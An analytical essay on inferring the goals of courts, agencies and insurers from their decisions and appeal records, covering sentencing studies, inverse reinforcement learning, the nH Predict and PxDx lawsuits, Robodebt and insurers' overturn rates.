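In *A Test of Racial Bias in Capital Sentencing*, Alesina and La Ferrara (2011) use appeal reversals to infer how US trial courts weigh errors. They model a court as minimising a weighted sum of two errors, sentencing someone to death who should have been spared and sparing someone who should have been sentenced to death. They call a court biased if the weights depend on the race of the defendant and the victim. Every death sentence goes automatically to a state appeal court, so defendants' decisions about whether to appeal don't affect which cases reach that stage.

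One test for racial bias in courts compares how reversal rates for white and minority defendants change with the victim's race, because cases against the two groups may differ in ways the data do not show. If courts are unbiased and make more errors against minority defendants when the victim is white, they should also make more errors against white defendants when the victim is white.

Bocconi University's *The Colours of Death Row* reports on 4,416 automatic appeals and 531 later petitions to federal courts between 1973 and 1995. In the automatic appeals, courts reversed 37.7 percent of minority defendants' sentences when the victim was white and 34.7 percent when the victim was not. In the federal petitions, the rates were 37.5 and 28.4 percent. For white defendants, reversal rates were lower when the victim was white, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Southern states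 accounted for the overall pattern.

There is good evidence that race affected these sentences in some way, although the larger gap comes from the smaller sample. Those federal cases had also survived earlier appeals, so they were already a selected group. The same pattern would also appear if the appeal courts favoured minority defendants whose victims were white. Alesina and La Ferrara thought left-leaning judges were most likely to do this, but found that those judges did not reverse differently from others.

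The study does not estimate how heavily any court weighed one kind of error relative to the other. Prosecutors in the study could not appeal a lesser sentence, so the data include no cases in which a defendant should have received a death sentence and did not. The reversals show that the weights probably differed between groups of cases, but not what the weights were.

### Inferring an organisation's goals from its choices

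Economists have also inferred the goals of public bodies from choices that nobody appealed. In 1964 Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, had data on how California chose routes for its freeways. McFadden, in *Daniel L. McFadden*, his Nobel Prize biography, recalls looking for a way to help her analyse them. His solution, now called the multinomial logit model, gives each possible route *i* a score *V_i*, which adds up its benefits and costs after multiplying each by a weight. The probability that the agency chooses a route is

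exp(*V_i*) / (exp(*V_1*) + exp(*V_2*) + … + exp(*V_n*))

The researcher looks for the weights that make the agency's choices most probable. If the agency often accepted $2 million in extra construction costs to save 100 homes, the weights will imply that it valued each home at $20,000 or more.

*The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (McFadden, 1975) describes the result as a rule the organisation behaves as if it follows, which is close to the definition of an effective objective. In the second part of the study, McFadden (1976) tested how the highway agency weighed costs and benefits and whether politics influenced its routes.

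*Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure* (Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar question about California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in 2008. It compares the planned stations with alternatives. The planners passed over some alternatives that would have raised incomes but lost votes, which implies a minimum value that they placed on votes. They also passed over alternatives that would have won votes but lowered incomes, which implies a maximum.

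If the planners believed the 2008 cost forecasts, they appear to have been willing to give up as much as 0.89 percent in income gains for each extra percentage point of the vote. If they expected the higher costs forecast in 2022, the figure falls to 0.14 percent. The estimate of how much they valued votes therefore changes by a factor of about six depending on which costs they expected.

*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) studies PROGRESA, a programme more like a benefits agency, which gave cash to poor families in Mexico and used a score to decide which households were eligible. A household could rank high because the programme favoured it or because it would benefit more from the money. To separate these explanations, the paper uses an early trial in which 320 randomly chosen villages joined the programme about two years before 186 others.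 It first estimates how much each kind of household gained, then looks for the weights on households and outcomes that best explain the ranking.

The score ranked indigenous households about 47 percent higher than others. But those households also gained much more from the programme. After accounting for this, the ranking was consistent with valuing them 11.7 percent less. Estimates of the value placed on particular outcomes were much less precise. For preventing a child's sick day, the best estimate was negative, although small positive values were also possible.

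Mexican officials built the score to identify poor households, not to predict who would gain most, and they built it before the trial results existed. We therefore cannot conclude that they cared less about indigenous families. Björkegren and colleagues note that the implied values can differ from the policymakers' own if policymakers misjudged the programme's effects. Likewise, an insurer may approve more requests from one group because those requests are stronger, and it may even hold that group to a higher threshold.

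### Separating preferences from mistakes

Machine learning researchers call the task of working out goals from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. They describe a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out all the reward functions under which a given pattern of behaviour would be the best possible. There are many, and they always include a reward of zero for everything, since every action is then equally good. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, multiplying both error costs by the same positive number doesn't change which decisions are best. Watching the same agent under many different conditions can remove much of the remaining ambiguity, as long as the agent always acts optimally.

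Real decision-makers do not always act optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

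If an insurer keeps refusing valid claims for expensive treatment, four different explanations fit its decisions. It may want to save money and be good at it. It may want to pay every valid claim but be systematically bad at recognising when expensive ones are valid. It may have no goal and follow a fixed routine. It might even want to lose money but do the opposite of what would achieve that.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last two, even though they sound silly. "It follows a fixed routine" is a simpler description than one that includes both a sensible goal and a realistic list of human biases. An agent with the opposite goal and an exactly backward planner is about as simple as the original. They conclude that choosing between the explanations requires assumptions about what people want or how they fail, which observation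 alone can't supply.

These results are less damaging to the study of an effective objective, which is defined by what it predicts. If two descriptions of the insurer predict the same response to every fine, deadline and budget, we don't need to choose between them. But the greedy insurer and the incompetent one should respond differently to a larger fine for wrongful denials. Armstrong and Mindermann are still right about motives. A court can't tell from an insurer's decisions whether it acted in bad faith without assuming something about how competent it is.

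Economists usually state the assumptions this kind of inference requires. Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) shows that researchers can detect mistakes if they specify which facts may affect a decision-maker's preferences. Suppose an agency may consider the size of a claim but not the applicant's age. Among claims of the same size, an adjudicator refuses older applicants whose claims are 80 percent likely to be valid and grants younger applicants' claims that are 50 percent likely to be valid. No single threshold would produce both decisions. The adjudicator either misjudged the claims or has a preference about age that the assumption rules out. Rambachan applied this approach to bail decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour.

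To get a single figure, Chen and colleagues have to assume that the cases on which decision-makers disagree are typical of the rest. In the example with four adjudicators, this assumption would give the wrong figure. Comparing the moderate and lenient adjudicators would put the share of valid requests in the whole caseload at 40 percent, because 40 of the lenient adjudicator's 100 extra grants were valid, but the true share was 60 percent.

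### A number, a range or a ranking

When only applicants can appeal, the record contains no wrongful grants. The two adjudicators in the example look alike from their denials alone, since 28 percent of the strict adjudicator's denials are wrongful and 30 percent of the inaccurate adjudicator's are. But the strict adjudicator makes 40 wrongful grants and the inaccurate one makes 120. The strict adjudicator therefore needs a lower threshold, while the inaccurate one needs better training or files.

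Random assignment can partly fill this gap. It gives each adjudicator about the same number of valid requests, so re-reviewing their denials is enough to compare them. The strict adjudicator issues 100 more denials than the moderate one and 60 more wrongful denials, which gives the same 60 percent as comparing their grants. The total number of wrongful grants remains unknown because it depends on how many requests were valid.

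Successful appeals are a poor substitute for the re-review because wrongly refused people can appeal at different rates depending on the adjudicator. Random assignment also fails if adjudicators affect the evidence as well as the decision, as hasty immigration judges do.

| Evidence | What it can show about the error-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| Appeals by applicants only | Nothing reliable |
| Random re-review of denials | Nothing without further assumptions, though it gives the wrongful-denial rate |
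| Random re-review of grants and denials in two groups | Sometimes which group faces the higher threshold |
| Random assignment and re-review of denials | A ranking of equally skilled adjudicators, and a range for those in the middle |
| Re-review of requests close to a recorded cutoff | A narrow range |

Estimating even a range for a single adjudicator requires re-reviewing many files. Suppose the strict and moderate adjudicators each had ten times as many cases, and investigators re-reviewed 400 denials from each. The estimate of 60 percent would have a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 7. An agency could get a more precise figure by pooling its adjudicators into stricter and more lenient halves, but that figure would describe the office as a whole.

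Decision systems that score requests with software are easier to study because the cutoff is often on record. Suppose an insurer automatically refuses requests that score below 70. Investigators re-review 200 requests that scored just above or below 70 and find that 55 percent are valid. The insurer's threshold for approval is then about a 55 percent chance that a request is valid, which implies that it treats a wrongful approval as about 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful refusal (0.9 to 1.6 times, allowing for sampling error).

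If the insurer believed that a score of 70 meant a 70 percent chance that a claim was valid, it meant to apply a ratio of 2.3, and the poorly calibrated software made it more generous than it intended. Correcting the scores while leaving the cutoff at 70 would then increase denials. An insurer that knew how the scores worked and wanted a ratio of 1.2 would lower the cutoff to 55 when it corrected them.

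## Testing whether a system relies on people not appealing

A recorded cutoff shows how strict a system is, but not why. An operator may be strict because the law requires it, or because most of the people it refuses will never appeal. Under the spending rule derived earlier, refusing a valid claim saves the most money when an appeal is unlikely. If the system follows that rule, wrongful denials should be more common among people unlikely to appeal, and denials should fall when appealing gets easier. The system should also keep refusing a type of request even after appeal bodies have repeatedly reversed those refusals.

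### Equal requests, unequal chances of appeal

To check the first prediction, an investigator has reviewers re-examine a random sample of both grants and denials, and uses an earlier year's records to estimate how likely each applicant was to appeal. The investigator then takes the requests that reviewers found valid, groups them by service, cost and strength, and compares how often the operator refused people who were likely to appeal and people who were unlikely to. If the system is merely inaccurate, the two refusal rates should be about the same.

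Here is a hypothetical result for 2,000 valid requests for one service.

| | Unlikely to appeal | Likely to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| All valid requests | 120 of 1,000 refused (12%) | 60 of 1,000 refused (6%) |
| Complete files | 12 of 400 refused (3%) | 24 of 800 refused (3%) |
| Incomplete files | 108 of 600 refused (18%) | 36 of 200 refused (18%) |

In the top row, the operator wrongly refuses people who are unlikely to appeal at twice the rate of others, but only because these people also send in less complete files. When files are equally complete, the rates are the same, so the gap is not evidence of exploitation.

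Adjusting for whether files are complete can hide exploitation too. If an insurer demands more records from patients it expects to give up, the insurer itself makes their files incomplete. The investigator therefore needs to know what the operator asked for, from whom and when.

An operator can target people who are unlikely to appeal only if it can predict who they are. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a December 2022 meeting of a UnitedHealthcare working group. The group considered using machine learning to predict which denials of post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) patients would appeal, and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer that only wanted to be accurate could use predictions of which appeals would succeed to approve requests it would otherwise wrongly deny.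 An insurer could use predictions of who would appeal to staff its appeals office, or to choose whom to refuse. The meeting doesn't show that UnitedHealthcare built such a model or how it would have used one.

### Missing documents

Insurers usually explain a high reversal rate by saying that doctors leave out records and supply them only on appeal. This is the best innocent explanation, but it fails for any reversal in which the insurer already had the decisive document. If the document arrived later, the next step is to find out whether the insurer had asked for it before refusing.

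An experiment would be a better test. The insurer could pick half of its incomplete requests at random and phone the doctors for the missing records before deciding. If missing paperwork is causing the wrongful denials, they should almost disappear in that half.

Whether the insurer then adopts the phone calls is also informative. Suppose it has 100 incomplete requests, of which 60 are valid and worth $1,000 each, and a call costs $10. As in the earlier examples, an appeal costs $200 to handle and 90 percent of appeals against wrongful denials succeed. For simplicity, assume that only people with valid requests appeal.

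| | Cost to the insurer |
|---|---|
| No calls, 10% of wrongly refused patients appeal | $6,600 |
| Calls for all 100 requests | $61,000 |
| No calls, all wrongly refused patients appeal | $66,000 |

An insurer trying to reach the right decision would call about missing paperwork however many people appealed, because the calls are cheap and they work. One trying to save money would call only if nearly everyone appealed. Missing paperwork can therefore start as an honest problem and persist because it is profitable. An insurer that refuses to make the calls has a weaker case that the problem is an honest one.

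### When appealing gets easier

Testing the second prediction requires monthly denials per 1,000 requests from before and after a change that makes appealing easier, and the same figures from a place without the change. Suppose one state starts automatically appealing every refusal of a scan by an insurer, and denials there fall from 120 per 1,000 requests to 90. In a neighbouring state without the change, they fall from 120 to 112. The estimated effect is 30 minus 8, or 22 fewer denials per 1,000 requests.

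If an insurer is merely inaccurate, its denial rate should not change immediately when appeals increase. The rate may fall later, because more appeals bring more corrections and an honest insurer may learn from them. A drop that starts before anyone has ruled on the new appeals can't come from those corrections, but it could still come from doctors sending better files or from another policy that took effect at the same time. Re-reviewing a sample of requests from before and after the drop would show whether the requests themselves had changed.

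Claim size also helps tell the two explanations apart. Once nearly every patient appeals, an insurer following the spending rule would stop refusing small claims but keep refusing large ones, because it still gains from those refusals. An insurer learning from its mistakes would have no obvious reason to treat small and large claims differently.

AI may now provide a natural test. Since 2024, services such as Fight Health Insurance and Claimable have used language models to draft appeals from a patient's denial letter and medical details. They reduce the work of appealing and may also make appeals more persuasive. Either effect should make a wrongful denial less profitable, so this test doesn't need to separate them.

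The national figures so far are only a starting point. KFF's appeal rates for Medicare Advantage were 9.9 percent in 2022 and 11.5 percent in 2024. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) gives about 12 percent for 2023, along with 3.2 million denials out of nearly 50 million decisions. In 2024 there were 4.1 million denials out of about 53 million decisions. Denials became more common from 2023 to 2024 while the appeal rate barely moved, so these figures show neither a surge of AI-written appeals nor a retreat by insurers. The 2025 figures, which insurers published in 2026, can't show any later change because they omit the number of appeals.

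A better test would follow hospitals that adopt the software on different dates. A large hospital sends an insurer thousands of requests, so the insurer would soon notice that the hospital had begun appealing nearly every refusal. If the insurer had been relying on people giving up, it should start to refuse a smaller share of that hospital's requests than of similar requests from other hospitals. Patients who use the software at home are harder to study because the insurer can't tell in advance who they are.

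If software raises the appeal rate from 10 to 60 percent, an insurer's average gain from wrongly refusing a $1,000 claim falls from $890 to $340. If the insurer then automates too, and cuts its cost of handling an appeal from $200 to $20, the gain rises to $448.

### What insurers gain from denials and paperwork

Economists have measured some of the savings directly. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (2023), by Zarek Brot-Goldberg and co-authors, studied prior authorization for prescription drugs in Medicare. Medicare assigns many low-income members to default drug plans at random, which lets researchers compare similar people under different rules. When a plan required authorization for a drug, members used it 26.8 percent less. About half of those deterred took a related drug instead, and the rest took none. The restrictions saved $96 in drug spending per person per year and added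 about $10 in paperwork costs.

Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence that authorization saves money, but it isn't evidence that insurers meant to deny valid requests. The paper also estimates that the savings probably exceeded what patients would have been willing to pay for the drugs, as they should under a sensible limit on spending. Some of the effect may come from doctors who never request the restricted drug, and appeal records would miss those cases because there is no refusal to appeal.

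In *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away* (2024), Abe Dunn and co-authors followed doctors' bills as insurers refused them and doctors resubmitted them or gave up. They estimated that billing problems cost doctors 18 percent of their revenue from Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, compared with 4.7 percent for Medicare and 2.4 percent for commercial insurance. These estimates include both the money doctors never collected and the cost of chasing it.

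Payers keep money when doctors give up, but commercial insurers caused the smallest losses, which counts against the idea that the profit motive explains most refusals. The comparison isn't a clean test of that motive, since private companies also run much of Medicaid. Like the drug study, it establishes an effect but not whether it was intended.

### Denials that continue after reversals

Testing the third prediction requires a record of the exact reason for each denial and the date the operator learned of each reversal. The investigator picks a narrow type of request, such as nursing stays refused on the ground that the patient could manage at home, and then uses re-reviews to find what share of valid requests of that type the operator refused in each month after the reversals began.

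Continued wrongful denials are weak evidence that an organisation plans to profit from them. An inaccurate system should make fewer of them if it learns from appeals, but many organisations don't learn, perhaps because the appeals office never tells front-line staff which decisions it overturned.

A more revealing test is to compare how fast the operator fixes different mistakes. Suppose an insurer rewrites one rule within two months of discovering that the rule approves invalid claims. For two years, it keeps another rule whose denials are overturned in 90 percent of appeals, mostly on the basis of files the insurer already had. Slow communication should have delayed both fixes. If the insurer is consistently quick to fix errors that cost it money and slow to fix those that save it money, accident is a poor explanation.

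If the investigator studies the types of request with last year's highest reversal rates, some of those rates will have been high by chance and will fall even if the operator's behaviour doesn't change. The investigator should therefore choose the types using one year's data and measure the response using the next year's. They should also exclude reversals that depended on new documents, because those give the operator little reason to change its rule.

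### The dispute over nH Predict

Some accusations in the lawsuit over nH Predict closely match the first and third predictions. nH Predict is naviHealth's tool for forecasting how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, based on what happened to similar patients. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, a longstanding critic of the industry, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

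The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors despite knowing it had a 90 percent error rate, and kept using it because only about 0.2 percent of policyholders would appeal. It also alleges that when a patient wins an appeal, the company immediately issues another denial, and that it pays the few claims that get near the end of the appeals process.

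The "error rate" is the alleged share of appeals that succeeded. If 0.2 percent of people appealed and 90 percent of them won, the wrongful-denial rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent. The 0.2 percent figure is also doubtful, because it matches KFF's appeal rate for a different market, the individual plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, and is far below the 11.5 percent KFF found in Medicare Advantage.

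UnitedHealth disputes both the numbers and the account of the tool. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), it says that the 90 percent figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, and it denies that the figure of over 80 percent for prior authorization applies to its own denials. It explains the tool most fully in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). There it says that about 2,000 care coordinators use nH Predict to plan patients' discharges, and that these coordinators can approve care but not refuse it. Only doctors, about 122 of them, can refuse care, and the company says they do so without relying on the tool.

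Even on that account, the tool could affect how many patients lose coverage. UnitedHealth Group says coordinators also use it to help decide when to review a patient's stay, and a doctor can end coverage at each review. If every review carried a 10 percent chance of a denial, a patient with three reviews would have a 27 percent chance of losing coverage, compared with 10 percent for a patient with one. Regular reviews also offer an innocent explanation for repeated denials, because a patient who wins an appeal in March may have recovered by April. To test the allegation, an investigator could compare how soon patients receive a new denial after winning an appeal with how soon similar patients receive one after a routine approval.

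The company's account also limits what the 97 percent overturn rate for naviHealth can show about nH Predict, because that rate is for prior authorization requests. UnitedHealth says its doctors never relied on nH Predict to deny those requests, and that coordinators stopped using it for them in May 2023.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let part of the case proceed (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). Patients normally have to finish Medicare's appeals process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them partly because the alleged repeat denials and late payments would make the process futile. He had to treat the allegations as true at that stage, so he did not decide whether they were. He dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims, breach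 of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

Humana, which also used naviHealth and faces a similar suit, drew the opposite conclusion from successful appeals. In *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), its lawyers argued that the plaintiffs' own wins showed appealing was not futile. That is a fair point about those plaintiffs, but their wins are not evidence about patients who never appealed.

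Better evidence may come from a March discovery ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the goals of nH Predict, the savings the company expected on post-acute care, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend that care. These documents could show whether managers counted on patients not appealing. UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the source code or information on its overall profits. The court postponed ruling on whether UnitedHealth uses the tool to decide coverage, which is the central factual dispute.

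The same order cites the Senate staff's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Blumenthal (2025), the senator who led the investigation, said it drew on more than 280,000 pages of company documents. The timing suggests that nH Predict may have contributed to the increase, but naviHealth also took over the reviews in 2019, so its staff or policies could have been the cause.

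UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, so denials there offer a useful comparison. If they rose just as fast, the tool is probably not the main cause. The court refused the plaintiffs' request for documents about policies at those facilities, so regulators may have to make this comparison.

The case had not reached trial by autumn 2026. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence and moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The new defence is that courts can't second-guess prices filed with a regulator. It responds to the argument in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for insurance that didn't include the promised review by clinicians.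 A jury could accept or reject that argument without deciding how many denials were wrong.

### Cigna's PxDx

The case against Cigna involves simpler software and bills for care patients already received. The software, PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), checks whether the treatment on a bill matches an accepted diagnosis. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims in bulk without meaningful medical review. According to Potter, the complaint gives the rate as about one claim per second.

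Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits. Cigna's *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) also argued that two of the plaintiffs had not been refused through PxDx. In March 2025, a judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits and three plaintiffs' other claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge accepted Cigna's evidence that those three had not been refused through PxDx. He did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had reviewed the remaining claims properly. The case was still open in August 2026, when both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

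The alleged speed is evidence of how Cigna reviewed claims, not of how often it was wrong. With a good list of matching codes, Cigna could reject an invalid bill in a second. A denial could also result from a doctor's office typing the wrong code, which the office could fix by resubmitting the bill. This is a version of the missing-documentation explanation.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna had estimated only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Any insurer needs such an estimate to staff its appeals office, so it doesn't by itself show that Cigna relied on people not appealing. It would be much stronger evidence if Cigna had chosen treatments for the PxDx list based on how few patients would appeal.

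## Checking whether the operator has shaped the appeal record

An operator can also influence the appeal record after a denial by choosing which appeals to fight. An insurer that concedes whenever a case might produce an unfavorable ruling will have few rulings against it, even if many of its denials were wrong.

### Why operators fight some appeals and concede others

The legal scholar Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), divided the parties who use the courts into *repeat players* and *one-shotters*. An insurance company is a repeat player because it handles similar cases year after year, and no single one matters much to it. Someone injured in a car accident is a one-shotter, who may never go to court again but has a lot at stake this time. If the insurer offers enough money, the injured person has little reason to hold out for a ruling that would help others. The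 insurer cares about future cases, so it can settle cases likely to produce a rule that hurts it and fight the ones likely to produce a rule that helps it. Galanter expected precedents to favour repeat players as a result.

One of his examples was the US government. The Solicitor General approved Supreme Court appeals for only a tenth of the defeats the government could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 percent of its appeals, but appellants in general won about two-thirds, so its selectiveness doesn't seem to have helped much.

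Galanter called his essay speculative. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* reports that many later studies have confirmed that repeat players tend to win, although better lawyers could also explain this. *Why the "haves" do not necessarily come out ahead*, a study of a British complaints scheme, tentatively suggests that large firms have less scope to pursue favourable rules in informal schemes, where the rules are looser.

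The incentive to concede can be strong. Suppose an insurer uses a disputed rule to refuse 10,000 claims worth $1,000 each, and 3 percent of the claimants appeal. Conceding all 300 appeals costs $300,000. If the insurer fights one of them to a binding ruling, it owes nothing if it wins, but owes all 10,000 claimants a total of $10 million if it loses. Fighting costs more on average whenever the chance of losing is higher than the appeal rate, which is 3 percent here.

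This ignores legal fees and assumes that concessions don't encourage other people to appeal. Galanter noted that settlements can work like precedents where claimants' lawyers share information. Where lawyers don't share it, an insurer that is 90 percent sure its rule is lawful should still concede. There would then be only weak evidence that the denials were wrong, from the concessions, or that the rule was lawful, from the lack of rulings against it.

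### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long an operator can keep using a method that a tribunal has repeatedly rejected. From 2015, the government compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their annual pay from tax records, spread evenly over the year. If the averaged figure was higher and the recipient could not disprove it, the government demanded repayment. This was much the same mistake as Michigan's wage averaging. An internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the Royal Commission's report.

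Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask the second tier, which usually did publish, to decide the case again. Citing the Royal Commission's report, Justice Kyrou (2024) writes in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioned the use of averaging and about 114 accepted it. The government did not challenge any of the 431.

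Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of those decisions in March 2017. He had asked the government specific questions about the law, but it left two unanswered and did not attend the hearing. Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful, and the government's lawyers concluded that they had no grounds to challenge his ruling. The official in charge of appeals later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the decision was correct.

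The government nevertheless kept averaging, arguing that some tribunal members had accepted it. This was a poor defence. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission found the 114 favourable decisions had not considered the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful.

Neglect explains part of this. The Royal Commission found that nobody had a system for monitoring the tribunal's decisions, and that the head of the department had not been told about the adverse ones. But there is also evidence of strategy: in May 2018, someone reviewing a decision advised against challenging it because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. That advice concerned a single case, so it cannot explain why the government did not challenge the other 430.

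An agency that wanted accurate debts would have stopped averaging or asked a higher body to settle the question. In a 2021 judgment quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), the Federal Court said that either step could have avoided the hardship the scheme caused. Averaging continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it was unlawful.

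Carney told the University of Sydney's *Unraveling robodebt* (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with only 0.05 percent of the unlawful debts. By the arithmetic above, an operator facing that rate would do better to accept its defeats quietly than to risk a binding ruling, even if it were 99.9 percent sure of winning.

The latest official report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two of the six people referred by the Royal Commission had engaged in corrupt conduct. One had misled officials preparing the original proposal in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither finding was about the failure to challenge the tribunal's decisions.

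The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-tier decisions that involve significant points of law. A new tribunal, which opened in October 2024, must publish them, and its president can send important cases to a senior panel. Kyrou, the president, acknowledged that an agency could still avoid the panel's ruling by settling, although he could then alert ministers and ask an oversight council to investigate.

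An agency can also disagree with a ruling. In October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced that it would review debts affected by a related practice, income apportionment, under its own reading of the law rather than a tribunal decision made that August. This time the department disagreed publicly, so outsiders at least knew that the decision had not changed its practice.

### Court rulings against Social Security

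The US Social Security Administration requests voluntary remands in about 15 percent of court cases, and these also end the case before a judge can rule. But unlike the insurer with the disputed rule, the agency concedes only decisions that broke its own policy, so conceding doesn't protect a policy that a court might strike down. Voluntary remands would be more suspicious if they were common when claimants challenged the policy itself, so an investigator should record what each claimant argued.

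Voluntary remands also affect the reversal rate. If the 43 percent remand rate for 2011 to 2015 includes voluntary remands at their usual rate of 15 percent of all cases, judges remanded 28 of every 85 cases the agency defended, or 33 percent.

When the agency does lose, it can limit the ruling's effect by refusing to treat it as binding in later cases, which is called *non-acquiescence*. Several US agencies have claimed the right to do this, but the lower federal courts have uniformly condemned it when an agency ignores an appeals court within that court's own region. Since 1985, Social Security has required its judges to follow their regional appeals court's rulings. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* argues that the agency can still avoid these rulings in practice, because it tells its judges to ignore a ruling until the agency has decided that the ruling conflicts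 with its policy and issued a formal notice.

The agency issued over 80 of these notices in about 30 years. Only three since 1990 were for the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for part of the Midwest, which published at least ten opinions against the agency in 2015. Many of those opinions may have found that a judge misapplied existing policy, which required no notice. A 2013 ruling by the Fourth Circuit, which covers several Atlantic coast states, is a better example. It required disability judges to give "substantial weight" to a finding by the Veterans Administration that a claimant was disabled. The agency's policy required judges only to consider such findings, yet the agency never issued a notice.

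The agency has a reasonable motive for resisting regional rulings, which is to treat claimants the same way across the country. An investigator could measure the ruling's effect by comparing grant rates for veterans before and after 2013, inside and outside the Fourth Circuit. If the ruling changed decisions, the rate should have risen more inside the circuit.

### Overturn rates in three insurance markets

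Health insurers' overturn rates differ widely between markets. KFF collected the 2025 figures for large insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care (which private insurers run for the states), and the federal marketplace (where people buy their own insurance). The figures omit the number of appeals.

| Market | Average overturn rate | Lowest | Highest | Automatic independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
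| Medicare Advantage | 67% | 40% (Kaiser Permanente) | Over 90% (Centene) | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care | 47% | 22% (CVS) | 81% (UnitedHealth) | No |
| Federal marketplace | 43% | 16% (Health Care Service Corporation) | 54% (Centene) | No |

The Inspector General has suggested that the last column may help explain the averages, because a plan that expects outside review has a reason to check its own denials carefully first. The risk to its star rating gives it another reason. Outside medical review is rare in Medicaid. Healthcare Dive reported that 14 of the 37 states the Inspector General studied offered it, and that only 5 percent of upheld denials went to such a review.

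Suppose a plan is deciding whether to uphold a denial of care worth *v*. Let *g* be the chance that an upheld denial reaches an outside reviewer, *r* the chance that the reviewer reverses it, and *f* the cost to the plan of an adverse ruling, including any damage to its rating. Conceding costs *v*. Upholding costs, on average,

*g* × *r* × (*v* + *f*)

If the care costs $10,000, an adverse ruling costs the plan another $15,000, and the reviewer is equally likely to rule either way, upholding a denial costs $12,500 on average when review is automatic. Conceding costs $10,000, so the plan should concede. If only 5 percent of upheld denials reach a reviewer, upholding costs $625 on average, and the plan should uphold the denial. With automatic review, the plan should concede even when the denial has a 55 percent chance of surviving, so it will reverse some denials it thought were probably right.

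Centene's figures fit this explanation. It overturned more than 90 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 54 percent in the marketplace and no more than 48 percent in Medicaid. Other insurers' figures fit less well. UnitedHealth overturned 81 percent in Medicaid without automatic review, and Kaiser Permanente overturned only 40 percent in Medicare Advantage with automatic review.

Reversal rates also vary within Medicare Advantage, where the same review applies to every service. According to another KFF analysis, plans eventually approved only 36 percent of appealed requests for long-term care hospitals and 43 percent of those for rehabilitation hospitals. These stays cost about $43,000 and $24,000 on average in traditional Medicare, so a fixed penalty for an adverse ruling gives plans less reason to concede than it would for cheaper services. The requests may also have been weaker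 than those for other services.

Automatic review is therefore plausibly part of the explanation, but comparing markets cannot establish how much it contributes. The markets cover different patients and services, and the HHS Inspector General's office noted that Medicare's administrators also check a sample of denials every year.

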